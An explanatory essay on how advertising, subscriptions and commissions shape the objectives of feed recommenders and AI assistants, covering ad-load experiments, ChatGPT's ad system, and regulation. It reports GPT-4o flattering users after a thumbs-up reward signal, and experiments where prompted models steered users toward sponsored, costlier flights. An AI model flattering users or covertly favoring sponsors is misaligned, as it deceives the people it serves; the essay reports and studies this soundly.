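A platform that keeps a single ranking will mostly serve its larger group of users. In the earlier three-item example, showing the celebrity quarrel earned 20 cents from a user who sees ads but lost 12 cents in expected renewals from a subscriber. The lecture earned 10 cents from the first user and 18 from the second. If a share $s$ of users subscribe and everyone gets the same ranking, the average values in cents are

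$$\text{quarrel}=20(1-s)-12s,\qquad \text{lecture}=10(1-s)+18s.$$

The quarrel ranks first unless more than 25% of users subscribe. If 6% subscribe, showing the quarrel is worth about 18 cents to the platform, and showing the lecture is worth about 10.5 cents. The platform earns 30 cents less each time it shows a subscriber the quarrel instead of the lecture, but the extra ad revenue from everyone else makes up for this.

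Personalization alone does not solve this problem. A model trained on everyone's behavior can learn that a particular subscriber dislikes quarrels and rarely watches them, and it can use the subscriber's plan as an input to its predictions. But if its training label is minutes watched, it will still favor whatever it predicts will keep that subscriber watching. To serve subscribers differently, the platform would have to change the label or the weights, not just the predictions.

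A platform that knew all these values would want separate rankings. With 6% subscribing, a second ranking would add an average of 1.8 cents per showing, or about 10%. But testing a ranking on renewals would be even harder than in the earlier example, which needed about 360,000 subscribers per group. If only 6% of users subscribe, a test that assigns all users at random would need six million people per group to include that many. A second ranking would also need its own tests and engineers, and a small subscription business may not justify the expense. Netflix did the opposite, adding a plan with ads to a subscription service, and it too describes a single reward system for its home page.

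Subscribers also see posts aimed at all of the platform's users. Creators who depend on ads or sponsors will keep making what the main ranking rewards, so a separate ranking for subscribers could do little more than reorder the same posts.

A different ranking for subscribers to an ad-free plan would therefore be strong evidence that revenue matters. The same ranking for both groups wouldn't rule this out, because advertising might still have set the objective for everyone.

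### How much do ads put people off?

Subscribing to an ad-free plan might change people's behavior even if the ranking stays the same. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) tested this with a browser extension similar to the one that had hidden toxic posts. In 2024, they recruited 1,810 US desktop users of Facebook, recorded their normal use for six weeks, and then randomly assigned them to groups. For one group, the extension hid most ads without changing any other posts.

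Before the experiment, about one in eight items in participants' main feeds was an ad. Hiding ads reduced the ad load by 82%, but people spent only 6% more time on Facebook, or about 40 seconds a day. In the main analysis, that increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though there was a clear increase in two analyses that gave less weight to extreme values. The results were similar after 19 weeks. Hiding ads also had no clear effect on how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks.

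A much larger experiment, by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, produced a similar result. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, a random 0.5% of all Facebook users saw no ads for nine years. The experiment covered phones as well as desktop computers and did not rely on volunteers. A 10% change in ad load changed time on Facebook by about 0.9% in the opposite direction, compared with 0.7% in the main analysis of the browser experiment.

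These results suggest that removing ads barely changes the behavior that a recommender learns from. People who choose to pay probably dislike ads more than the participants did, so their behavior might change more. But if someone watches and clicks on much the same posts with or without ads, a recommender trained on engagement would probably show them much the same feed after they subscribe.

The extension also made ads less relevant for a second group by replacing many of them with ads Facebook had chosen for other people. The number and position of ads stayed the same. After six weeks, these users clicked on fewer ads but spent about as much time on Facebook as before. Over 19 weeks, however, their time on the site fell by 13%. A platform could therefore lose more of people's time by showing them irrelevant ads than it would gain by removing ads. Meta's less personalized option might have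 a smaller effect, since Meta still matches those ads to the current session and to basic facts about the user.

Facebook could apparently show many more ads, since raising someone's ad load by 10% would reduce their time on the platform by about 0.7%, and they would still see about 9% more ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' model includes two reasons Facebook might still limit ads. Advertisers may pay less for each ad when there are more of them, and users who leave make the platform less attractive to their friends. Participants with more Facebook friends did see fewer ads, as the model predicts, and so did those the researchers expected to be most sensitive to ads. About two-thirds of the daily variation in ad load came from lasting differences between users, which suggests that Facebook adjusts the number of ads to the person.

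### Would a paid Facebook earn as much?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their results to simulate three versions of Facebook. One relied on ads, as Facebook does now. Another had no ads and charged everyone the same fee. A third let users choose between the free service and an ad-free subscription, as Meta does in Europe.

Profits were slightly higher with advertising than with the compulsory subscription, but the difference was not statistically clear. Users were better off with ads, because the fee drove many of them away and left fewer people for the others to interact with. Ads benefited the company mainly by letting it charge advertisers different prices to reach different groups of users. When users could choose between ads and a subscription, about 17% subscribed, but profits, time spent and users' total benefit hardly changed.

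The comparison depends on an estimate of what people would pay. Participants had said how much money they would want for giving up Facebook, and people usually ask for far more to give something up than they would pay to keep it. The researchers therefore multiplied the answers by 0.05, a figure based on earlier research. With a higher multiplier, the compulsory subscription would look more profitable.

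A more important limit for the study of recommenders is that the simulations assume the same content under every revenue model. The researchers reach their conclusion about efficiency while "holding constant the quality of content on the platform." The simulated subscribers pay for today's Facebook without the ads, so the results cannot show what a Facebook funded by subscriptions would promote. People might pay more than the simulations suggest if that Facebook improved its feed, or less if removing quarrels made the site less lively.

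The simulated 17% is also below the 25% at which the lecture ranks above the quarrel in the shared-ranking example. That threshold comes from invented prices, but it illustrates how a plan could attract millions of subscribers without changing the main feed's objective.

### Using ads to sell subscriptions

A platform that offers both ad-supported and ad-free plans can also use ads to make people want the ad-free one. Goli, Reiley and Zhang, in *Personalized Versioning*, studied this at the online radio company Pandora. Reiley and Zhang worked for Pandora's parent company. The free and paid plans had the same catalog and interface and differed mainly in whether they had ads.

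In 2016 and 2017, Pandora varied the frequency and length of ad breaks for over seven million listeners. The effect on subscriptions leveled off in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. A company that evaluated an increase in ads after six months would therefore see most of the new subscriptions but not all of the lost listening.

In a simplified version of their model, a listener prefers to subscribe when

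$$\alpha z>\beta p,$$

where $z$ is the ad load on the free plan and $p$ is the subscription price. The terms $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much the listener dislikes one more ad and one more dollar of cost. Suppose a subscription costs $5 a month. Someone who would pay $1 a month to avoid each hourly ad will subscribe once the free plan has more than five ads an hour. Someone who would pay only 25 cents needs more than 20 ads an hour, and might stop listening long before then.

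Pandora would therefore gain by giving more ads to listeners who are close to subscribing and fewer to those who would never pay. Goli and colleagues used the experiments to predict how each listener would respond, then calculated the best way to redistribute the ads. The change would raise subscription profits by 7% without reducing advertising profit. Pandora would need at least 22% more ads to sell as many subscriptions if it treated everyone alike. But listeners' average benefit would fall by 2%, and those most willing to pay seemed likely to lose more.

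A company cannot know exactly what each customer would pay, so it makes the cheaper version unpleasant enough that people who value the product highly choose the expensive one. Economists call this screening. Goli and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Joacim Tåg in which consumers end up worse off after a company introduces an ad-free subscription, because the company then shows more ads to people who don't subscribe. Acemoglu and colleagues reached a related conclusion about users who underestimate how misleading ads can be.

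Whether a paid plan affects the recommender depends on what the company withholds from free users. According to *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, a company should restrict free users' content when ads earn a lot but annoy people little, since few people would subscribe to avoid such ads. The *New York Times*, for example, limits free articles and shows ads to subscribers too. When ads are both lucrative and annoying, the company should give everyone the same content and charge for removing the ads, as X and YouTube do. In intermediate cases it should use both methods, as Netflix and Spotify do. The theory therefore gives X and YouTube no reason to show subscribers better posts, though it does not consider how ranking affects engagement.

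The same model predicts that a company will invest less in content quality when ads become more profitable. The company then wants free users to see more items, because each item can carry an ad, so it loses more subscriptions with each improvement in quality.

Meta's option with less personalized ads includes unskippable ad breaks. It resembles a deliberately worse version of a product, but it may steer people toward consenting to personalized ads rather than paying, because consenting removes the breaks for free. BEUC considers the breaks an unlawful degradation of the service and argues that having less data does not require Meta to interrupt people. Meta says the breaks help advertisers reach a wider audience when it has little data for targeting, and that this lets it keep the option free.

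## Do the same incentives reach AI assistants?

People can now use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, with ads or pay for a plan without them, much like the choice Meta offers in Europe. ChatGPT works as a recommender, even without a feed, whenever someone asks which dishwasher to buy, which articles to read or what to do about a leaking roof. It picks a few items from many and puts them in order. Its choices may influence people more than a feed's do, because someone who gets three suggestions in a paragraph can't scroll down to see more.

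*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) linked people's conversations with assistants to their searches and browsing, and found that assistants can move people toward brands they had not engaged with before. However, the study did not experimentally vary what people saw, and someone who asks about running shoes may already be planning to buy some.

### Rewards in place of clicks

A feed's prediction model learns from what people click and watch. An assistant first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it on judgments of its answers. In a common method, human raters compare two answers to the same question, and a separate reward model learns a score $r$ for each answer so that

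$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. The developers then adjust the assistant to write high-scoring answers. This process doesn't produce a short list of weights like X's, so if the scores happened to favor one airline, the preference would lie somewhere in the model's billions of parameters.

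Companies also learn from users directly, through thumbs-up buttons and return visits. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. In November the *New York Times* reported that users in the test had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

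ChatGPT showed no ads at the time, and the company behind it earned most of its money from subscriptions. A flattering version of the model still passed a launch test, which fits the evidence from Netflix and Spotify that subscription services also rely on measures of how much people use them.

### Ads below the answer

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads for free users and subscribers to Go, its $8-a-month plan, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The test began in the United States on February 9. OpenAI shows ads only to logged-in adults on those two plans, and its more expensive plans have no ads, according to the company's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI does not show ads to people it predicts are under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.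 It has since expanded the program to 89 countries.

At first, OpenAI said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had interacted with, and put the most relevant one first. In May it added a self-service tool for advertisers and the option to pay per click, as it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the current method as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a standard auction of this kind, the ad with the highest product of bid and relevance wins, and its owner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

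$$\text{price}=\frac{b_2\,q_2}{q_1},$$

where $b_2$ is the runner-up's bid and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the relevance scores of the winner and the runner-up. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5, and a grocer bids $2 with a relevance of 0.9. The meal kit wins by 2 to 1.8 and pays $3.60, although the grocer's ad suits the conversation better. OpenAI says that it selects ads mainly by relevance, but it has not published how much a high bid can make up for a poor match.

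Advertisers have not bought all the ad space in ChatGPT, and OpenAI has signed deals with the ad-technology companies Magnite and PubMatic to fill what is unused, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. While space goes unsold, longer conversations earn OpenAI little, because an extra message may carry no ad. OpenAI will have more incentive to lengthen conversations if demand for ads catches up with the available space.

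OpenAI has also introduced Sponsored Agents, chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an ad, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that OpenAI is testing them with some American advertisers, labels the conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from the original chat. A sponsor has no obvious reason to let its agent recommend a rival's product.

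ChatGPT's ad business reportedly reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within six weeks, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the figure at $1 billion on August 31. It was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These figures scale up a short period to a full year, so a shopping peak inflates the last one. OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so most of it must come from sources other than ads.

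### Which routes does the separation close?

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ads run on separate services, models and code from those that write the answers, so an answer can appear on time even if the ad system fails. One part of the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for possible ads. A language model trained to select candidates then narrows them down, and other checks remove ads that break the rules, have run out of budget or don't fit. An auction tool sets the placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

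Search Engine Land reports that, according to OpenAI's Asad Awan, the answering model has no information about whether ads are present and cannot refer to them unless a user asks about one. If all this works as described, an advertiser's bid cannot change the answer above its ad. But money can influence a recommender in other ways, and separating the ad system from the answering model does not block all of them.

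| Route | What it would look like in ChatGPT | Closed by the separation? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit boost | An instruction to favor an advertiser's product in an answer | Yes, for bids in the ad auction |
| Training signal | Higher rewards for answers that lead to ad clicks | No |
| Launch metric | Releasing whichever model brings in more ad revenue | No |

Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of its answering model, and one ends more answers with a follow-up question. Its users send 5% more messages, which creates room for more ads. If OpenAI chose the version that earned more revenue, it would release that one, even though it favored no advertiser and the ad software had not altered it. OpenAI could choose a version that turned more conversations toward shopping for the same reason.

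OpenAI has made promises about these routes too, though outsiders cannot check them by looking at how the software is structured. It says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. Awan said the company puts user trust first, then value to users, value to advertisers and revenue. When OpenAI expanded the test in March, it cited steady trust metrics, few dismissed ads and improving relevance. Those are measures of the ads, and the company has not said whether or how it weighs advertising revenue when it chooses between the models that write answers.

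*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users without access to the training data cannot tell whether OpenAI has tilted responses toward a product. The center also doubts that advertisers will settle for a labeled box when people come for the conversation. There is no public evidence of such a tilt in ChatGPT's answers, and Sponsored Agents give advertisers their own conversations with users without tilting those answers.

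### What outsiders can measure

Researchers have started collecting the ads that ChatGPT displays. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. *CHO-Bench* (2026), a test of how systems rank ads for chatbots, draws on 3,602 ad observations from 127,801 American conversations, or about one for every 35 conversations, although some conversations may have been ineligible for ads.

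Counts like these describe the ads and their audience. An audit of the answers would need to compare what ChatGPT recommends with and without an advertiser's money. OpenAI introduced ads country by country, so a researcher could have asked the same questions in Britain and the United States before and after Britain got ads in August 2026. A chatbot's wording and choices vary from one attempt to the next, so detecting a small rise in how often answers name a brand, from 30% to 33%, would take about 3,800 answers in each group.

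Such a comparison could reveal an instruction that applied only where ads were running. It would miss a change to a model that OpenAI uses everywhere, because answers in both countries would shift together. A comparison of free and paid accounts has the same weakness, and the plans may also use different models. Researchers could instead track companies' products before and after the companies began advertising, much as Chen and Tsai followed products when Amazon ran out of stock. But a company that starts to advertise may also get more press coverage, which could lead an assistant to mention it more often even if the assistant doesn't favor advertisers.

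Ads that an assistant's owner didn't sell can also get into its answers. Many assistants fetch information from outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them. *Ads for Agents* (2026) confirmed 101,363 addresses offering such tools and examined ads in the results they return. The assistant reads those results before it answers, whereas ChatGPT places its own ads below the finished text. The money goes to whoever runs the tool or sells the ad, so it gives the assistant's owner no direct reason to favor the product.

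### Telling a model to favor a sponsor

Several experiments have tested how assistants respond to commercial instructions. Wu and colleagues gently prompted 23 leading models to favor sponsored flights, and most recommended one that cost about twice as much as the alternative, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which set out to reproduce the result. That paper found that a request for a table, about 30 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models. A table presumably makes the price difference hard to leave out, but users who don't suspect a problem may not think to ask for one.

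According to the review of earlier work in *Ads for Agents*, users often fail to notice ads in chatbot answers even when the ads are disclosed. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads in its answers. Participants struggled to detect the ads and rated the answers with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and less trustworthy.

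Disclosure may therefore lose a company some trust that concealment would have preserved, at least until someone exposed it. *Monetizing Intelligence* describes an experiment by Qin and colleagues that also suggests this. An advertising label on a product that users had explicitly asked for made the assistant seem less neutral and reduced users' trust in it.

The researchers in these experiments wrote the instructions or the ads themselves. Their results show that a company could make an assistant steer people toward sponsors without many users noticing, but not that ChatGPT does this. OpenAI's separation is meant to keep such instructions away from the answering model.

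### Commissions at the checkout

OpenAI arranged to earn money from shopping before it sold ads. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, and it charged merchants a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said it did not favor items sold this way in product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, their order could depend on factors including price, availability, quality and whether the merchant had enabled Instant Checkout.

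OpenAI described that last factor as a way to improve the user's experience, and buying in one place is convenient, but it is also the factor that earned OpenAI a fee. The same ambiguity arises when Amazon favors goods it has in stock. In March 2026 OpenAI said it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products.

If assistants earn commissions, their incentives will resemble those of a shop that ranks products by profit margin, but an assistant can also choose which features of a product to mention. It could promote the grinder with the higher commission by dwelling on its quiet motor and leaving out its price, without any change in rank order that would reveal the bias.

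### Assistants without ads

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and sponsored links, and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to maximize the time people spend in conversation. Claude could still help with purchases that users ask for, and Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it revisited the policy. Perplexity, an AI search company among the first to show ads, told reporters the same month that it was phasing them out because they could make people doubt its answers.

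Other companies' positions are less firm. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune. Google already sells ads above, below and sometimes within AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads elsewhere in its apps, so it can earn advertising money from a chat that contains no ads.

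A company that gives up ads still has financial incentives. Unlike a video feed, an assistant uses a noticeable amount of computing power for every answer. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent. The company keeps $17 from someone who sends 300 messages a month and $5 from someone who sends 1,500. As long as both renew, it gains from shorter answers, cheaper models and tighter limits on use, much as the streaming service saves money by playing songs with lower royalties. It also has a reason not to draw out conversations, unless longer ones persuade people to renew.

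Usage fees create the opposite incentive, because assistant companies charge software developers by the token and so bring in more from a longer answer. If a company sells a million tokens for $15 and produces them for $5, an 800-token answer earns 0.8 cents above cost and a 400-token answer earns half as much. Businesses can see their bills and compare suppliers, which limits how much a company could lengthen answers to earn more. Both incentives are inferences from prices. The flattery in GPT-4o is better documented, and a promise to avoid ads would not have prevented it.

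### When is an answer worth an ad?

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model an assistant company that decides, question by question, whether to include an ad in its answer to a nonpaying user. Answers without ads build up good experiences that make people more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. Answers with ads earn money immediately, but repeated ads drive people away. Since both kinds of answer cost the same to produce, the company should include an ad when

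$$P_{\text{ad}}\,R>\beta\,(V_{\text{free}}-V_{\text{ad}}).$$

Here $P_{\text{ad}}$ is the chance that the user reads an answer with an ad, and $R$ is the expected revenue if they do. $V_{\text{free}}$ and $V_{\text{ad}}$ are the user's expected future value to the company after each kind of answer, and $\beta$ discounts money that arrives later.

In a hypothetical example, an ad on a question about mattresses would bring in 20 cents if the user read the answer, and an ad on a question about grammar would bring in 2 cents. Users read 90% of answers with ads, so the mattress ad is worth 18 cents and the grammar ad 1.8 cents. If the right side of the formula is 5 cents, the company should show only the mattress ad. In this model, ads can also lead users to subscribe sooner, because people who have seen many ads are more willing to pay to avoid them, as Pandora's listeners were.

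Ads are a company's better option when they pay well or users don't mind them, but not when subscriptions are worth more or users can easily switch to a rival. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, showing many ads raised revenue at first but shrank the audience and slowed the growth of subscriptions. Removing the ads later did not fully reverse these losses.

OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, so even the peak rate of $3 billion a year in ad revenue comes to $2.50 per user. A year of the Go plan costs $96. If ads deter one person from subscribing for a year, OpenAI loses as much as it earns from showing ads to 38 average users. But users in rich countries are worth far more to advertisers than the average user, and Go subscribers also see ads. The model also assumes that ads drive people away. On Facebook, removing ads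 for nine years had only a small effect on use, and if people tolerate ads in ChatGPT equally well, OpenAI should show more of them.

*Monetizing Intelligence* considers the whole menu of plans instead of single answers. Its platform has no rivals and chooses the quality, ad load and price of each plan. Consumers differ in $\theta$, the amount they would pay for one more unit of quality. A better cheap plan can tempt customers on expensive plans to switch down, so the platform values an improvement for a consumer of type $\theta$ at only

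$$v(\theta)=\theta-\frac{1-F(\theta)}{f(\theta)},$$

where $F(\theta)$ is the share of consumers who value quality less and $f(\theta)$ is how common that type is. If $\theta$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this simplifies to $2\theta-1$, which is negative for the lower half of consumers. A platform that relies on subscriptions therefore offers them nothing useful. For someone at 0.4, the value is −0.2, so advertising that brought in more than 0.2 per unit of quality would be enough to make some service profitable.

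Some people on the plans with the most ads gain from this, since they would otherwise have had no useful assistant. People on plans with fewer ads or none lose. Suppose the best plan is worth $30 a month to a heavy user, and a middle plan is worth $18 and costs $10. The middle plan leaves that user $8 better off, so the platform can charge at most $22 for the best one. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to $15 and its price stays the same, the platform can raise the price of the best plan to $25 without improving it.

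In this model, limiting advertising can help consumers, and a moderate limit can help them more than a ban. Fewer ads make the cheaper plans more useful, which forces the platform to give its best customers a better deal. A ban removes the income that made free service worth providing. When computing gets cheaper, the platform offers better answers with fewer ads. Its total advertising revenue can still rise if costs fall far enough, because better answers make the remaining ads more valuable.

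## Is it easier to change the ranking directly than the revenue model?

Limits on advertising and moves to paid plans change what a company earns, but they affect its recommendations only if the company then changes the ranking. A company can also change the ranking without changing what it sells or to whom, as X did in 2026 when it changed the points for a like and a reply. Changing the revenue model takes much longer, because the company has to set prices, persuade people to pay and sometimes satisfy regulators, as Meta has been trying to do with its ad-free plan since 2023.

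Being able to change a ranking quickly matters little if nobody with access to the software wants the change. Companies can alter their rankings whenever they like, and usually do so in ways that make them money. Users and governments may want other changes, but they have much less control over the software.

### From survey answers to a ranking score

A company can ask people whether they value a video, but few people answer surveys, and a recommender has to score far more videos than anyone could be asked about. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes how researchers at Meta dealt with these limits on the video feed of a large social media platform, which the paper does not name.

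The researchers first asked users, right after a randomly chosen video, how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like that one. The five possible answers ranged from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The question followed skipped videos as well as watched ones, so the answers covered videos people disliked. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, then weighted them to correct for the kinds of users who rarely respond. They asked other users either whether a video was worth their time or how well it matched their interests.

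The researchers then tested whether the answers predicted behavior. A model using each person's recent activity and information about the video correctly predicted whether they would come back to watch videos the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. Adding either of the other answers made no clear difference.

Most viewers never see the survey question, so a second model estimates $p$, the probability that a given viewer would answer positively about a given video. Its training data are the survey responses, with the two positive answers counted as yes, the two negative ones as no, and neutral ones left out. Its inputs include the video's subject, signs that the viewer dislikes similar material, and predictions the recommender already makes, such as the chance of a like.

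The recommender uses $p$ to adjust the ranking score:

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\alpha\,[\,p>0.76\,]-\beta\,[\,p<0.38\,]\,(0.38-p)$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A video with a high $p$ gets a fixed bonus, $\alpha$. A video with a low $p$ gets a penalty that grows as $p$ falls, at a rate set by $\beta$. The researchers do not publish either value, so this example uses invented values of 0.05 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$.

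| Video | Old score | $p$ | Adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.55 |

The order reverses, although the old scores still make up most of the new ones. Excluding neutral answers, the researchers set the upper cutoff so that viewers would have answered yes for about 80% of boosted videos. They accepted 60% accuracy for demotions, so viewers would have been inclined to come back for about two in five demoted videos. The penalty is close to zero just below the lower cutoff, which limits the harm from these mistakes.

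In a 14-day A/B test, the new score raised visits per user by 0.03%. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is about one extra visit a year. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. Complaints fell more, with reported content down 1.4% and "not interested" responses down 2.6%.

### Where the company's motive runs out

An ad-funded company has a good reason to adopt a signal like this one. If a new ranking makes visits 2% shorter but 3% more frequent, total time rises by about 0.9% and the company earns more. If visits become only 1% more frequent, total time falls by about 1% and the company earns less, even if users like the new feed just as much.

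The survey question about returning has a similar limit. People might say they are very likely to return because they know they have trouble staying away, so what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreish content could earn a bonus. Asking whether a video was worth someone's time comes closer to asking whether they benefited from it. People's answers to that question tended to agree with their answers about returning, but they did not improve the forecasts of next-day visits. A company that picked its questions by whether they improved those forecasts would drop the one about people's time.

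Bakhshi and colleagues argue that ranking by what users intend can resolve the trade-off between growth and responsibility. Their results support this for complaints and visits over two weeks, but they acknowledge that the test does not establish longer-run value to users, and they report nothing about revenue or well-being. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, less divisive feeds also kept people's attention, so there may be many improvements a platform can make without losing money. A company can make those voluntarily under any revenue model. It has much less reason to make changes that help users by reducing their use, such as getting a teenager to close the app and sleep.

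### A campaign against late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes a 2022 campaign in which one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people to sleep. The platform earns money from ads and from commissions on virtual gifts to livestreamers and products sold through videos. It worried that people who stayed up too late would eventually lose interest in the app, and it also wanted to look responsible.

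Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a random 10% of users. It removed the bonus for each user as soon as they had received one of the videos. The campaign lasted about a week, and the researchers followed 200,000 users, half of them from the 10% eligible for the bonus.

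About 18% of the eligible group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign, the eligible group as a whole spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos for them to discover that they liked them. The boost showed them one, and the recommender learned from their response. After the campaign, it showed the eligible group more videos about games, anime, sports and celebrities, and fewer about books and the news. As expected, people who never opened the app at night did not change their behavior.

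Random assignment makes the rise in late-night use credible, but the explanation for it is an inference from what people saw afterward. The feed also changed little. During the campaign, celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06%. At 400 recommendations a day, this is about one extra celebrity video every eight days, averaged over the eligible group. The recommender may have become better at choosing videos within each category, which these totals would not show. The celebrities may also have made staying up more appealing. Users watched a larger share of what they were shown in almost every category, which fits either explanation.

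If the recommender did learn from the campaign, the platform undermined its own message by continuing to train on engagement. It could have left responses to the reminders out of the training data, or stopped counting minutes after 1 a.m. as a success. Both would have been small software changes, but the second would have reduced the recommender's reward for showing people whatever keeps them awake.

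### Buttons and chronological feeds

Users can also try to correct a feed themselves. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. It compared the recommendations people got after rejecting a video with those of a control group whose rejections never reached YouTube. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, meaning videos similar to the rejected one, while pressing "not interested" prevented only 11%. YouTube objected that it does not intend these buttons to block whole topics. That is a fair point about the 11%, but people who press "not interested" may expect it to do more.

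A button for rejecting recommendations reduces the platform's revenue only slightly because most users never press it. Low use also limits how much such controls can change the feed's overall objective. The recommender can still optimize for watch time and use each rejection as data for predicting what that user will watch.

A chronological feed removes the prediction model from the ordering, but it is expensive for a platform that sells advertising because people spend less time there. When Facebook and Instagram gave the feed to randomly chosen users in 2020, those users spent much less time on the platforms. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. After three months, the researchers found no clear effect on political polarization. Engagement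 ranking had apparently been promoting some kinds of bad material and holding back others, so removing it was only partly an improvement.

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, or building a picture of each user from personal data. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make that option easier to find and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed. The right to choose another ranking helps users less if the company controls the default and can restore it whenever they reopen the app.

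### What the law requires of recommenders

Some laws and proposals now go beyond offering a choice.

| Law | Effect on recommenders | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their recommenders create | In force, with preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta in 2026 |
| KIDS Act (EU) | Limits on designs that encourage excessive use by minors | Proposed in September 2026 |
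| Digital Fairness Act (EU) | Switches to turn off addictive features | Proposed in November 2026 |
| SB 976 (California) | Minors need parental consent for personalized feeds | An appeals court let most of it take effect in September 2025 while the case continued |
| SAFE for Kids Act (New York) | Similar to California's law | Passed in 2024, with draft rules published in September 2025 |

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require companies to examine how their recommenders might cause harm and to take effective steps to prevent it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Act does not specify which weights to use. The European Commission has used the duties in these articles to challenge feed design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker,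 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

The European Commission made a similar case against Meta in July 2026. It thinks Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*). The Commission also says Meta overlooked data on how much time minors spend on its apps at night, according to *Zasvojljiva zasnova Instagrama in Facebooka* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

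The demand to change the recommender targets the hidden objective directly, but compliance would be hard to verify. Meta could cut the weight on comments and raise the weight on predicted viewing time. It could also adopt a survey signal like the one its researchers tested, which raised engagement, and point out that the signal relies on what users say. To prevent this, a regulator would have to choose its own measure of success, such as minors' use after midnight, and ask for the results of live tests.

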